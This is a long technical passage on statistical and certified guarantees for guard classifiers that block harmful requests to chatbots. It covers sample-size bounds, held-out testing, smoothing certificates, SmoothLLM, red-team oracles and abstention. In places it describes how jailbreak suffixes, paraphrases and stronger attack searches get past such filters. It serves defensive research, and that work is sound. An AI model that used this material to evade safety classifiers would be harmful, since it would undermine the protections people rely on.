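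The proof compares a voter's errors on the requests it was trained on (the kept requests) with its errors on the omitted ones. On the kept requests, RERM makes at most as many robust errors as the best classifier in the class. A coin flip decides whether each request is kept, so the difference between errors on omitted and kept requests depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, and d limits that complexity.

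Both 2026 papers are preprints, and as of early October neither appears to have a published follow-up. Their different proofs of the realizable rate corroborate each other, but only Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the sharper agnostic rate. They disclose that the main technical ideas came out of a long iterative process with the AI models ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, and they take full responsibility for the content. Their proof for the realizable case is short enough to check by hand.

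### At most 60d errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri consider a sample of n requests where some classifier in the class is right on every allowed rewording of every request. For each request, they build the exact vote from the other n − 1 and test it on all the rewordings of the request left out. They prove that the number q of requests for which the vote gets some rewording wrong is at most 60d, however large n is.

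For each of these q requests, pick one rewording that fooled the vote and call it the failing wording. Then consider the classifier that RERM produces from each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the full sample.

Half of the subsets omit a given request, and the classifiers trained on those subsets are exactly the ones that voted when it was removed. The vote got the failing wording wrong, so at least half of these classifiers did too, which is at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ classifiers. This is true for each of the q failing wordings, so on average, a classifier gets at least q/4 of them wrong.

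It follows that at least one classifier in 16 gets q/5 or more of them wrong. If fewer did, the average would be below

(1/16) × q + (15/16) × (q/5) = q/4

By Sauer's lemma, the class can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong verdicts on the q failing wordings, assuming q is at least d. At least 2ⁿ/16 subsets lead to classifiers with q/5 or more errors, so some single pattern with that many errors must come from at least

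2ⁿ / ( 16 (eq/d)^d )

subsets.

But a classifier is right on every rewording of the requests it was trained on. If it gets a request's failing wording wrong, its subset must have omitted that request. All the subsets that lead to the common pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more requests, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot be large. With d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It also fails at q = 60d for every larger d.

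This argument requires voting, because a single RERM classifier can fail on a removed request without any other classifier failing on the same wording, which leaves no shared failures to count.

### A sample size for d = 10

Base requests are drawn independently, so a removed request is as good a test as a new one. Averaged over possible training samples, the robust error of a vote trained on n − 1 requests is therefore at most 60d/n. For d = 10 and a target of 1%, this gives

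n = 60 × 10 / 0.01 = 60,000

The rate d/ε alone gives 1,000, and the remaining factor of 60 comes from the proof. This constant is loose, since solving the last inequality directly for d = 10 gives q ≤ 348 instead of 600, which lowers the sample size to about 35,000. The cut-off of q/5 was also chosen for convenience, and the argument gives no reason to expect a real vote to make anywhere near 348 errors.

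A sample of 60,000 requests guarantees an average error of 1%, so an unlucky sample could still give a worse classifier. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a separate vote on the first t requests for every t from about n/4 to n − 1, and take a majority of the votes. They don't give the constant for this step, but Montasser's version has a factor of 4.82. If that factor carries over, then with another factor of 2 for the final majority, the sample size for 95% confidence is about 790,000.

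### The number of training runs

Nobody can train 2ⁿ classifiers, so a practical version has to sample the voters. The sampled vote has to stay close to the full vote on every wording at once, because the attacker will look for one where the two differ. This is why the number of voters depends on d*.

| Learner | Realizable sample size | Agnostic sample size | Calls to RERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RERM alone | No guarantee for some classes | No guarantee for some classes | 1 |
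| Boosting (Montasser and colleagues) | d·d*/ε, with log factors | d·d*/ε², with log factors | About n^d |
| Bagging (Montasser) | d/ε | d/ε², with log factors | About d*, or d* log n in the agnostic case |
| Binomial bagging, sampled (Hanneke and Shaeiri) | d/ε | Not covered by the proof for sampled voters | About d* + log n for each of roughly 3n/4 votes |
| Binomial bagging, exact (Hanneke and Shaeiri) | d/ε | d/ε² | Exponential in n |

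The table leaves out constants and terms in δ. The exact version is only of theoretical interest, because in the agnostic case with 1,000 training requests, even the smallest of its votes needs 2³³³ calls to RERM, about 10¹⁰⁰.

Montasser also proves that the dependence on d* is unavoidable for learners that know the class only through calls to RERM. For every d and every sample size, he constructs classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner limited to d* − 1 calls can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even though some classifier in the class has zero robust error. With d = 10, 2,046 calls may not be enough, even with unlimited data. Without an attacker, a majority vote of three ERM classifiers is optimal in the realizable case.

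The proof uses classes so large that many classifiers fit the sample perfectly, so RERM is unlikely to return the right one. Montasser then shows that, for any d* − 1 returned classifiers, there are two wordings that each of them treats the same way, although the right classifier blocks one and passes the other. A random relabelling of the inputs hides which wording should be blocked. However the learner combines the returned classifiers, it can therefore do little better than guess, and its average robust error is above 49%.

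These are worst-case classes, and for many natural classes d* is much smaller than 2^(d+1). For feed-forward networks of on-off units, it is at most polynomial in d. But d grows with the number of weights, so for a guard model with billions of weights, even d* = d would require an impossible number of training runs. Every voter would also have to run on each incoming request. A developer can train the voters in parallel, which boosting does not allow. The developer could train only five or ten and take a vote, but neither theorem guarantees that so few are enough.

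Some classes do allow the learner to replace the vote with a single classifier. Take any collection of members, and look at the wordings on which fewer than a share 1/K of them disagree with the majority. If some member of the class always matches the majority on all those wordings, it can stand in for the vote. The smallest K (2 or more) for which this works is the projection number of the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a proper learner then needs a realizable sample of order

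( K d log K + log(1/δ) ) / ε

even with an attacker. In the six-request example K is 15, because at most one of the 15 classifiers disagrees with the majority on any wording, yet none of them blocks everything. In the merged class that defeats every proper learner, no finite K works.

### What the guarantees require

The theorems allow any rewording map, but they assume the learner has the right one. In the realizable case, both 2026 learners use the map only through RERM. In the agnostic case, they must also check votes for robust errors. Binomial bagging does this on the held-out requests when it chooses the cut-off, and Montasser's boosting does it on the training requests. In both cases, the developer needs a procedure that finds a fooling wording whenever one exists, for every request and every classifier or vote the learner has to check, but doesn't need a list of all the rewordings.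 A later section covers rewording maps the learner does not know.

RERM must also find the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the data it receives, which no known training method guarantees for large neural networks. It must return the same classifier whenever it receives the same requests. Ordinary training depends on random seeds and the order of the data, but a developer could fix the seed and sort the data.

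As with the earlier bounds, base requests must be independent draws from one distribution. Otherwise a removed training request no longer represents a new one, and the limit of 60d errors on the sample does not bound errors on future traffic.

In the agnostic case, the guarantee is also only that the vote's robust error will be close to that of the best classifier in the class. If that classifier has a robust error of 20%, more data brings the guarantee down towards 20% but not below it. A later section discusses why the best achievable error may be high.

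Exact search is probably the hardest requirement to meet with paraphrases. Suppose a developer uses a fixed procedure to list 50 paraphrases of any request. The training code can check all 50. If the other conditions hold, the theorems apply in full to the map that assigns each request its 50 paraphrases, but they don't cover any other wording.

Adversarial training usually searches for wordings that fool the current model, so the wordings it checks change as the model changes. No single smaller set of rewordings describes what the search covered. The counting proof requires each classifier to be right on every rewording of the requests it was trained on. If the search missed a wording, the classifier may get it wrong even though the request was in its subset, so an error no longer implies that the request was left out of the subset. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging improves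 robustness when adversarial training replaces RERM.

An adaptation of their agnostic argument gives a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose that, for an average voter, a share β of its own training requests still have an allowed wording that fools it. The average robust error of the majority vote is then at most about 2β, plus a term that shrinks like √(d/n). If β is 4%, the bound stays at or above 8% for any sample size. In the film-review experiment described earlier, a greedy search missed a successful wording for at least 3.9% of the reviews, although that model had not been trained to resist such wordings. The developer cannot measure β with the search used in training, because that search misses these errors.

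## Putting a number on a trained classifier

Most of the worked examples so far used a VC dimension of 10 or 100. For a guard model with billions of weights, the VC dimension d is so large that the general bounds require far more data than anyone has. Developers can still get a useful upper bound on robust error, either by testing a trained classifier on held-out requests or by proving that certain changes to a request cannot alter the classifier's output.

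### The general bounds at full size

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives an upper limit on d, with explicit constants, for networks of ReLU units. These units output a weighted sum of their inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A network with 768 inputs and one hidden layer of 768 units is small enough to be the last stage of a guard model. It has 591,361 weights, and the paper's formula limits its d to about 19.6 million. With d at that limit and ε = 1%, the realizable rate d/ε is about 2 billion requests.

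Most guard models are transformers, networks in which the representation of each token draws on the other tokens through a mechanism called attention. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, show that d is at most of order LW log(TW) for a transformer with W weights, L layers and inputs of T tokens. They also construct transformers that nearly reach this limit. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that researchers have turned into a guard model, has about 8 billion weights and 32 layers. With inputs of 1,000 tokens and a constant of 1, the formula gives

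d ≈ 32 × 8 × 10⁹ × log₂(8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³

At ε = 1%, the rate is about 10¹⁵ requests, almost a billion times the 1.26 million records in the *HaloGuard 1.0* training corpus.

The theorem also assumes "hard" attention, in which a token draws only on the positions with the highest scores. Real models use softmax attention, a weighted average over all positions. For softmax attention, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound that grows like the fourth power of the input length when the architecture is fixed, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 16. The paper's lower bound grows only in proportion to length, so the true rate of growth is unknown.

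A cruder argument gives a smaller number. If a computer stores each of the 8 billion weights in 16 bits, the class contains at most N = 2^(1.28 × 10¹¹) classifiers. One with robust error above ε makes no robust mistakes on n requests with probability at most e^(−εn). Summing over the whole class, the chance that any such classifier looks perfect is at most N × e^(−εn), which is no more than δ if

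n ≥ ( ln N + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

Here ln N is 8.9 × 10¹⁰, so ε = 1% takes about 8.9 trillion requests, or 7 million times HaloGuard's corpus. This figure includes all constants. It also holds for RERM with any rewording set, however large, because the argument uses only the number of classifiers. The argument doesn't cover the class on which every proper learner failed, because that class was infinite.

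These sample sizes are so large because the theorems cover every distribution of requests and every setting of the weights, including those that no training run would reach. In practice, much smaller samples can work. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, trained and validated a filter with 400 harmful prompts, along with harmless ones. The filter was a version of DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million weights, and it caught all 120 harmful prompts in the test set. This result is consistent with the general bounds, though they cannot explain it.

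The numbers are more reasonable if the developer freezes the encoder and trains only a final linear layer. Llama-3.1-8B produces embeddings with 4,096 coordinates, so d = 4,097. The realizable rate, d/ε, then gives about 410,000 requests, a third of HaloGuard's corpus, while the agnostic rate gives about 41 million.

### Testing a classifier that no longer changes

Once training is over, the developer has one classifier and no longer needs a guarantee for the others. Setting N = 1 in the last formula makes ln N zero, and the required sample shrinks to

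n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, that is 300 requests, whatever the size of the model.

The developer first freezes everything that affects the verdict, including the weights, the threshold and any instructions in the model's prompt. They then draw new harmful requests and run the classifier on every wording in U(x) for each one. A request counts as a failure if the classifier misses any of its wordings. If the true robust miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 requests is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when p is 0.299%. With no failures, the 95% upper limit on the robust miss rate is therefore about 0.3%.

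A few failures raise the limit without ruining it:

| Failures in 1,000 requests | 95% upper limit on the robust miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 5 | 1.05% |
| 20 | 2.89% |

These limits come from the exact binomial calculation, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson method. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but looser when failures are rare. With confidence 1 − δ,

true rate ≤ observed rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

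For 1,000 requests and 95% confidence, the added term is 3.9 percentage points, so a test with no failures gives a limit of 3.9% instead of 0.3%.

The number of rewordings affects only the running time. With 147,351 wordings per request, as in the example with three synonym swaps, a classifier that handles a thousand wordings a second would take about 41 hours to run the whole test.

If the search is incomplete, the failures it finds give only a lower bound on the robust miss rate. Suppose it finds a valid rewording that gets past the classifier for 80 of the 1,000 requests. The robust miss rate on the sample is then at least 8%, and the 95% lower limit for new requests is about 6.6%. The search may have missed such rewordings for any of the other 920 requests, so the developer cannot give an upper limit below 100% without knowing how often the search misses them.

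Measured robustness can change a great deal when someone improves the search for attacks. *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) corrected a technical inconsistency in an existing attack on language models. That alone lowered the measured robustness of most non-random defences by more than 30%, to nearly zero. The same attack still failed more than 60% of the time against defences that add random noise. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the noise disrupting the search and don't take it as evidence that no successful attack exists.

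### A test set that has already been used

The 0.3% limit is valid only if the test requests had no influence on the classifier. Suppose a developer builds 100 versions, each with a true robust miss rate of 0.5%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 requests. Each version has a probability of 0.995^1000, or 0.7%, of having no failures. If the versions fail independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one has no failures. The developer would choose that version and report a limit of 0.3%, even though its true miss rate is 0.5%.

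If the developer chose all M versions before the test, the correction is small. Replacing δ with δ/M makes the limits for all M versions hold at once, so the limit for the best version is still valid. With 100 versions and no failures, the limit becomes ln(100/0.05) / 1,000, or about 0.8%.

Usually, though, each version depends on how the previous ones did. M then has to count every version the developer might have built if the results had been different. If the developer tests 20 versions and learns only whether each had any failures, there are up to 2²⁰ − 1 possible versions, and the limit for a version with no failures is 1.7%. A developer who reads the failed requests and adds them to the training data gets much more information from each test. In the worst case, M could be as large as the number of weight settings, which would again require 8.9 trillion requests, so it is much easier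 to collect a new test set.

### How certificates give an upper limit

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the classifier's verdict on a given request. If the verdict is also correct, the request's robust loss over that set is 0, without any search. Therefore

robust error ≤ P[ the request has no certificate for the correct verdict ]

The developer can estimate the right-hand side on held-out requests. If 920 of 1,000 have certificates, 8% do not. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% upper limit of about 11.9%, and the exact binomial limit is 9.6%. Both limits apply only to the changes that the certificates cover.

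Certificates and search together bound the robust error from above and below. If 80 of 1,000 sampled requests lack certificates, and a search within the certified set finds failing wordings for 30 of those 80, the robust error on the sample lies between 3% and 8%.

Some methods produce certificates by random sampling, so they have a small chance, at most α, of wrongly certifying a request that some allowed change can get past the classifier. Such a request goes uncertified with probability at least 1 − α, so the limit must be divided by 1 − α. For α = 5%, a limit of 11.9% becomes 12.5%.

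Published certificates for text mostly cover small edits:

| Method | Source | Certified result | Changes covered | Does it cover paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Kumar and colleagues | 92% or 100% of harmful prompts, depending on the filter | Inserted tokens, up to a chosen limit | No |
| Smoothing with random tokens | Chen and colleagues | 2.02 tokens on average | Replaced tokens | Only if very few tokens change |
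| Smoothing with random tokens | Chen and colleagues | 6.41 tokens on average | Tokens added at the end | No |
| CluCERT | Wang and colleagues | 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news, 1.16 for school maths | Replaced words in a shortened text | Only if very few words change |

### Erase-and-check

The simplest of these methods dates from 2023. It defends against an attacker who leaves a harmful prompt intact and adds tokens to get it past the filter. The basic version assumes the added tokens all come at the end. The system runs its filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit. If the filter flags any of these, the system blocks the prompt.

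If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt. So if the filter flags the original, the system also blocks every such extended version. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered prompts, which Kumar and colleagues measured as 92% for Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT. If the 120 prompts that the DistilBERT filter caught were independent draws, the 95% upper confidence limit on its robust miss rate for added tokens is 2.5%.

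The method becomes slow when the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, because the system has to check the prompt with every small subset of tokens removed. With the DistilBERT filter, checking a harmless prompt took 0.32 seconds on average when removing up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds when removing up to six. Each extra check is also another chance to block a harmless prompt by mistake. In the version that defends against text added at the end, the two filters still passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts when erasing up to 20 tokens.

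The proof fails if the attacker changes a single word of the original request. Erasing cannot restore that word, so the filter never receives the prompt it is known to flag.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle changed words. It turns any base classifier into a smoothed one that classifies many noisy copies of a request. The noise can take the form of hidden tokens:

1. Make many copies of the request and hide each token in each copy with probability q.
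2. Run the base classifier on every copy.
3. Block the request if the share of copies that it flags, g(x), is above a threshold.

Now let an attacker replace t tokens. With probability q^t, a copy hides all t of them, and it then looks the same whether it came from the original request or the altered one. Only the remaining copies, a share 1 − q^t, can receive different verdicts. Therefore

g(altered request) ≥ g(x) − (1 − q^t)

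For example, let q = 80% and suppose that the base classifier flags all 1,000 copies of a harmful request. Then g(x) is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for 1,000 test requests without a failure. If the attacker changes three tokens, g can fall by at most 48.8 percentage points, to 50.9%. With a threshold of 50%, the smoothed classifier still blocks the request, regardless of which three tokens the attacker changes or what replaces them. Four changes could lower g to 40.7%, so the certificate covers at most three changes.

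The drawback is that the base classifier receives very little of each request. At q = 80%, a 20-token request keeps four tokens on average, and the classifier has to detect the harm from those. With less noise, it receives more of the request, but the certificate needs a much lower threshold. At q = 10%, a certificate for two tokens requires a threshold of at most q², or 1%, so the system would have to block any request with more than 1% of its copies flagged.

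Chen and colleagues derive the corresponding limit for any kind of noise. They assume that only g(x) is known about the base classifier, and look for the worst classifier consistent with that value. This classifier mainly flags noisy copies that the original request produces often and the altered request rarely. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of fixed capacity with the most valuable items for their weight. One ranks the copies by how much likelier they are under the original request, then flags them in that order until their total probability reaches g(x). This gives the exact answer, so nobody can prove a larger certified size from g(x) alone.

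The tests used AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, with language models as base classifiers. The classifiers' instructions were worded so that none of the normal requests in the tests was flagged. With GPT-4o and noise that swaps tokens for random ones, the average certified size was 2.02 tokens. For added endings it was 6.41 tokens, while attacks of this kind typically add about 20. The paper's abstract attributes the 6.41 figure to GPT-4o, but its results table attributes it to Llama-3-8B.

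A better classifier would not raise the first figure much. Chen and colleagues estimate that even human judgement would certify only 2.12 tokens on average, because changing one or two words can make a harmful request harmless. The data behind *HaloGuard 1.0* has the same property by design, since it pairs every harmful subcategory with harmless counterparts that keep the topic and vocabulary and change only the intent or framing. If a counterpart differs from a harmful request by two tokens, a correct classifier cannot have a two-token certificate for that request.

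This rules out certifying robustness to paraphrase by counting changed tokens. The two earlier questions about moss share almost no words, so a certificate around one that was wide enough to include the other would also cover nearly every other request of similar length.

### Synonyms and edit distance

A certificate could ignore most of these unrelated requests if it covered only synonym swaps. Wang and colleagues take a step towards this with CluCERT, which fills the hidden positions with synonyms so that the base model reads more ordinary text. A language model first shortens the input to its most informative words. CluCERT then generates 1,000 versions with random synonym swaps, groups them by their embeddings, keeps the largest group and takes the majority verdict. The grouping should remove versions whose meaning has changed.

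In the same tests, an older method that only hides words certified 1.24 words for film reviews, 2.78 for news and 0.80 for school maths. CluCERT without the grouping step reached 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05, so most of the improvement comes from the synonyms. None of these certified results is for harmful requests.

The proof also has weak points. It multiplies the possible change in the verdict shares by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how stable the meaning is under the swaps. A smaller γ gives a larger certified size, so the certificate is only as reliable as the value chosen for γ. Unlike a hidden token, which looks the same whatever word was there, a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so versions of the original and altered texts can differ even when CluCERT swaps out every word that the attacker changed. Finally, the certificate applies to the shortened text, but a change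 to the full text may affect which words the language model keeps.

Edit distance requires a different kind of noise, because an insertion shifts every later token by one position. Deleting tokens at random instead of hiding them solves this, since a copy then doesn't show where tokens are missing. If the noise deletes each token with probability q, then t token insertions, deletions or replacements lower g by at most 1 − q^t, the same limit as for hidden tokens. At q = 80%, the earlier example would again give a certificate for three edits. This covers a few typing errors or inserted words, but not a rewritten sentence.

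### Certifying regions of meaning

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to certify regions of embedding space, which could in principle contain complete paraphrases. They trained three classifiers of toxic text, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each classifier, they embedded 10,000 toxic texts and drew boxes around the embeddings. The last layer of each classifier is linear apart from a final step that preserves the order of the scores, so the lowest harm score in a box occurs at a corner that is easy to calculate. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

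No arrangement of boxes passed this test for any of the three classifiers. This does not prove that a harmful text can get past the classifier, because the failing corner may not be the embedding of any text. Passing would also have proved little, because with Llama-3.1-8B a single box contained only 23% of new toxic texts, so most harmful inputs would have fallen outside the certified region.

Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same embeddings. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, they report coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. These figures do not bound robust error, because they describe embeddings drawn at random from the fitted distributions, whereas an attacker searches for gaps.

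### When a guarantee depends on how attacks behave

SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, also uses noisy copies, but it protects a chatbot directly, without a separate misuse classifier. It changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy of a prompt, collects the chatbot's answers and follows the majority. Its guarantee applies to prompts in which an attacker has added a string of characters to a harmful request, and depends on the assumption that the string always stops working once at least k of its characters change.

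Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion weights each. The attacks became less effective as more characters changed, but their success rate did not drop to zero at any particular k. For one attack on Llama 2, the success rate followed the curve

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which levels off at 1.3%. They propose a weaker assumption, that after at least k changes the string still works with probability at most ε. For ε = 5%, this curve gives k = 6.

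In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and the system changes 24 characters at random. At least six of the changes fall in the string about 98% of the time. The attack therefore fails on each copy with probability at least 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%, and it fails on a majority of three copies more than 98% of the time.

However, the new assumption has to hold for each string separately, while the curve gives an average over many. Suppose that 4% of strings survive any number of changes and the rest never survive six. The average success rate after six changes is then 4%, which appears to satisfy ε = 5%. But adding copies would not stop the surviving 4%, so the majority vote would succeed against at most 96% of attacks.

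Neither assumption is plausible for paraphrase. A reworded request does not need an added string that breaks easily, and people and language models can usually still read a sentence with a few wrong characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also tested an attack that rewrites prompts in ordinary language, and found that more characters must be changed to reach the same ε for this attack. They leave changes of meaning to future work.

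## When the defender does not know all the rewordings

A developer who trains a classifier against a modelled rewording set U(x) will still meet users who choose wordings outside it. Suppose a user with harmful request x submits the wording A(x). Then

P[ h passes A(x) ] ≤ P[ h passes some z in U(x) ] + P[ A(x) is not in U(x) ]

where every probability refers to harmful requests. The last probability is the coverage term. If the robust miss rate is 2% and 15% of harmful requests arrive in wordings outside the set, the classifier misses at most 17%. As with balls in embedding space, more training data lowers only the first term, so the total stays above 15%.

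The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every wording outside the set gets past the classifier. If the classifier blocks 60% of them, the rest add only 6 percentage points to the miss rate, for a total of at most 8%. The theory doesn't predict what share the classifier will block, so the developer would have to measure it on wordings outside the set.

Past attacks can be used to estimate the coverage term. If 150 of 1,000 recorded attacks fall outside the set, the 95% upper limit on the term is about 17%. However, logs contain wordings, not base requests, so someone has to guess the base request x before checking whether a wording belongs to U(x). Logs of detected attacks also leave out many successful ones, because a harmful request that the classifier passed may go unnoticed.

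A bigger problem is that users react to the classifier. If it starts to block the wordings that worked last month, people who relied on them have a reason to try others, so better training on U(x) can raise the coverage term. If everyone switched to wordings outside U(x), the bound would guarantee nothing, even with a robust miss rate of zero. Performance on old attacks is also a weak guide to performance on new kinds. In the persuasion experiment described earlier, accuracy on the omitted kind ranged from 78% to 95%.

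### Learning from an attack oracle

A developer can learn about U(x) from attacks instead of writing it down. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, assume that the set exists but give the learner no description of it, not even the list of candidates used in strategic classification with an unknown graph. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled request to a perfect attack oracle, which either returns an allowed rewording that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists.

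Their simplest algorithm is a loop of attack and correction:

1. Start with any classifier and go through the training requests in order.
2. For each request, ask the oracle for a rewording that fools the current classifier.
3. If the oracle returns one, add it to a list with the correct label of the request, and update the classifier on that list.
4. Repeat until a complete pass produces no failures.

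In the realizable case, the final classifier correctly classifies every allowed rewording of every training request. The loop can therefore replace RERM when the defender does not know U(x).

The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension, L, which is defined by a game. In each round, an opponent shows the learner an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent announces the correct one. The opponent can announce any label as long as some classifier in the class agrees with all the labels so far. L is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. It is never smaller than d, because the opponent can show the inputs of a shattered set and contradict every prediction.

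But L can be much larger than d. Cut-offs on a harm score, for example, have d = 1. With 1,024 possible cut-offs, the opponent can force 10 mistakes by repeatedly choosing a score in the middle of the remaining range and contradicting the learner. If the score can be any real number, the opponent can do this forever, so L is infinite. L is also infinite for linear classifiers with real-valued weights.

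Each failing rewording in the loop is a mistake in this game. Some classifier in the class is right on all of them, so a learner that plays the game optimally makes at most L updates. The final classifier depends on at most L training requests, so the same kind of argument as for the 2019 vote gives a sample size of order

( L + log(1/δ) ) / ε

and the number of oracle calls is about L times as large.

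If the earlier linear layer on a frozen encoder uses 16 bits for each of its 4,097 weights, the class has at most 2^65,552 members. A learner that predicts with the majority of the classifiers still consistent with the data eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so L is at most 65,552. With ε = 1%, and ignoring constants and the δ term, the loop needs up to 430 billion oracle calls and 6.6 million requests, compared with 410,000 requests at the rate d/ε.

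With voting, the sample size no longer depends on L, but the number of oracle calls still does. Montasser and colleagues first achieved this by running the loop inside the 2019 voting method. In 2026, Montasser pointed out that bagging lets the combination run with far less computation. The table gives the realizable case without constants, logarithmic factors or terms in δ.

| Method | Sample size | Oracle calls |
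|---|---|---|
| Loop alone | L/ε | L²/ε |
| Loop inside the older voting method | d·d*²/ε | L × 2^(d²·d*²) |
| Loop inside bagging | d/ε | L × a polynomial in d and d* |

With d = d* = 10, the exponent in the middle row is already 10,000.

Some dependence on L is unavoidable. Suppose a harmless request has rewordings with every harm score up to some unknown value s, while a harmful one has rewordings with every score above s. Only a cut-off at s classifies all of them correctly. Knowing the distribution of base requests doesn't help the learner find s, so it has to narrow s down through attacks. With 1,024 possible values, a learner that tests one cut-off at a time may need about 10 calls, and the general lower bound shows that no method can always succeed with fewer than about 5. Montasser and colleagues prove that a class is learnable with a perfect attack oracle only if L is finite, whereas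 a finite d is enough when the learner knows U(x).

In the agnostic case, a simple algorithm guarantees a robust error of at most twice the best in the class, plus ε. A second method gets within ε of the best, but the number of oracle calls it needs is exponential in the sample size.

### Red teams as imperfect oracles

Many developers use red teams, which are people or programs that search for inputs on which a model fails. A red team can return failing rewordings, as the oracle does, but it cannot confirm that none remain, because its search is incomplete. The loop then ends when the team stops finding failures, even if some remain.

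Montasser and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. The attacker can have any level of skill but must not change over time. The developer has it attack the current classifier on new requests, one at a time, and updates the classifier after each successful attack. Training stops when a classifier survives enough attacks in a row, about 1,400 for the linear layer above with ε = 1% and 95% confidence. Since up to 65,552 earlier classifiers may fail first, training could take 92 million attacks.

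If some classifier in the class resists this attacker completely, the same attacker's success rate against new requests is at most 1%. A different attacker may succeed far more often. A company that trains against an automated red team therefore gets a guarantee that covers only that program, and the company's users may behave quite differently.

The developer could also keep updating the classifier after deployment. The total number of successful attacks then never exceeds L, whatever the rewording set and even if the attackers change their methods. This again assumes that some classifier in the class has zero robust error. The developer must also find out about every success and learn the correct label, which is difficult because a successful attack is one the filter missed. The theorem does not limit how long the L successes may take, so a month without a successful attack does not prove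 that there will be no more.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar requests

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) does not need a rewording set. Its learner receives n labelled requests from ordinary traffic and a batch of n new, unlabelled requests. An attacker who knows the training data and the algorithm may have replaced any number of requests in the batch with anything. The classifier can abstain on a request, for example by sending it to human review.

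The guarantee limits the share of the batch that the classifier accepts and mislabels, and the share of ordinary requests on which it abstains. It cannot limit how much of the batch the classifier abstains on, because an attacker could replace the whole batch with unfamiliar requests, and abstaining on all of them may be the right response.

Abstention is necessary because the training data may contain no information about a new request. For example, a sample of only gardening questions does not determine the label of a question about medication. The abstention rule must also depend on the new batch. If the rule is fixed in advance and the classifier mislabels even one wording without abstaining, an attacker can fill the batch with copies of that wording and raise the error to 100%.

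Suppose, for example, that every request has a position on a line, and harmful requests occupy one unknown stretch of it. The 99 training requests are all harmless and divide the line into 100 gaps, one of which must contain the harmful stretch. A filter that abstained in every gap would send practically all new requests to reviewers, but never abstaining would let every harmful request through.

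Now a batch of 1,000 requests arrives, 710 of them ordinary and 290 harmful. One gap contains 300 requests, and no other gap contains more than 40. The filter sends the 300 to human review and passes the rest. All 290 harmful requests are in the crowded gap, so the reviewers see all of them, along with 10 ordinary requests. The positions alone do not prove this, but they do guarantee that the filter passes at most 40 harmful requests. An attacker who sent only 30 requests might have gone unnoticed. A future ordinary request has about a 1% chance of falling in the attacker's gap if that gap is average, or 5% if it is the widest.

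The algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class with finite d:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled requests with ERM.
2. Among all the classifiers that agree with h on every training request, find the one that disagrees with h on the most accepted requests in the batch.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever they disagree, then go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

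In the example, h passes everything, and the first classifier that Rejectron finds blocks the crowded gap. With ε = 4%, the algorithm then stops.

The proof assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to the class and stays the same. That rule agrees with h on the training requests, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If h mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the batch among requests that were still accepted, the correct rule would disagree with h on all of them, and Rejectron could not have stopped. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

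Rejectron never abstains on a training request, and so it rarely abstains on new ordinary ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, it does so on at most a share

( (2d/ε) × log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ) / n

The two limits pull against each other. With d = 10 and a million requests in both the training sample and the batch, the formula gives:

| Limit on errors in the batch, ε | Limit on abstention for ordinary requests |
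|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 42% |
| 0.01% | No guarantee |

When the two limits are equal, both shrink like √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. A lower bound shows that no learner can do better in general, and that the training sample and the batch must each have about d/ε² requests. For d = 100 and ε = 1%, that is a million requests in each, compared with 10,000 labelled requests when new traffic resembles old traffic.

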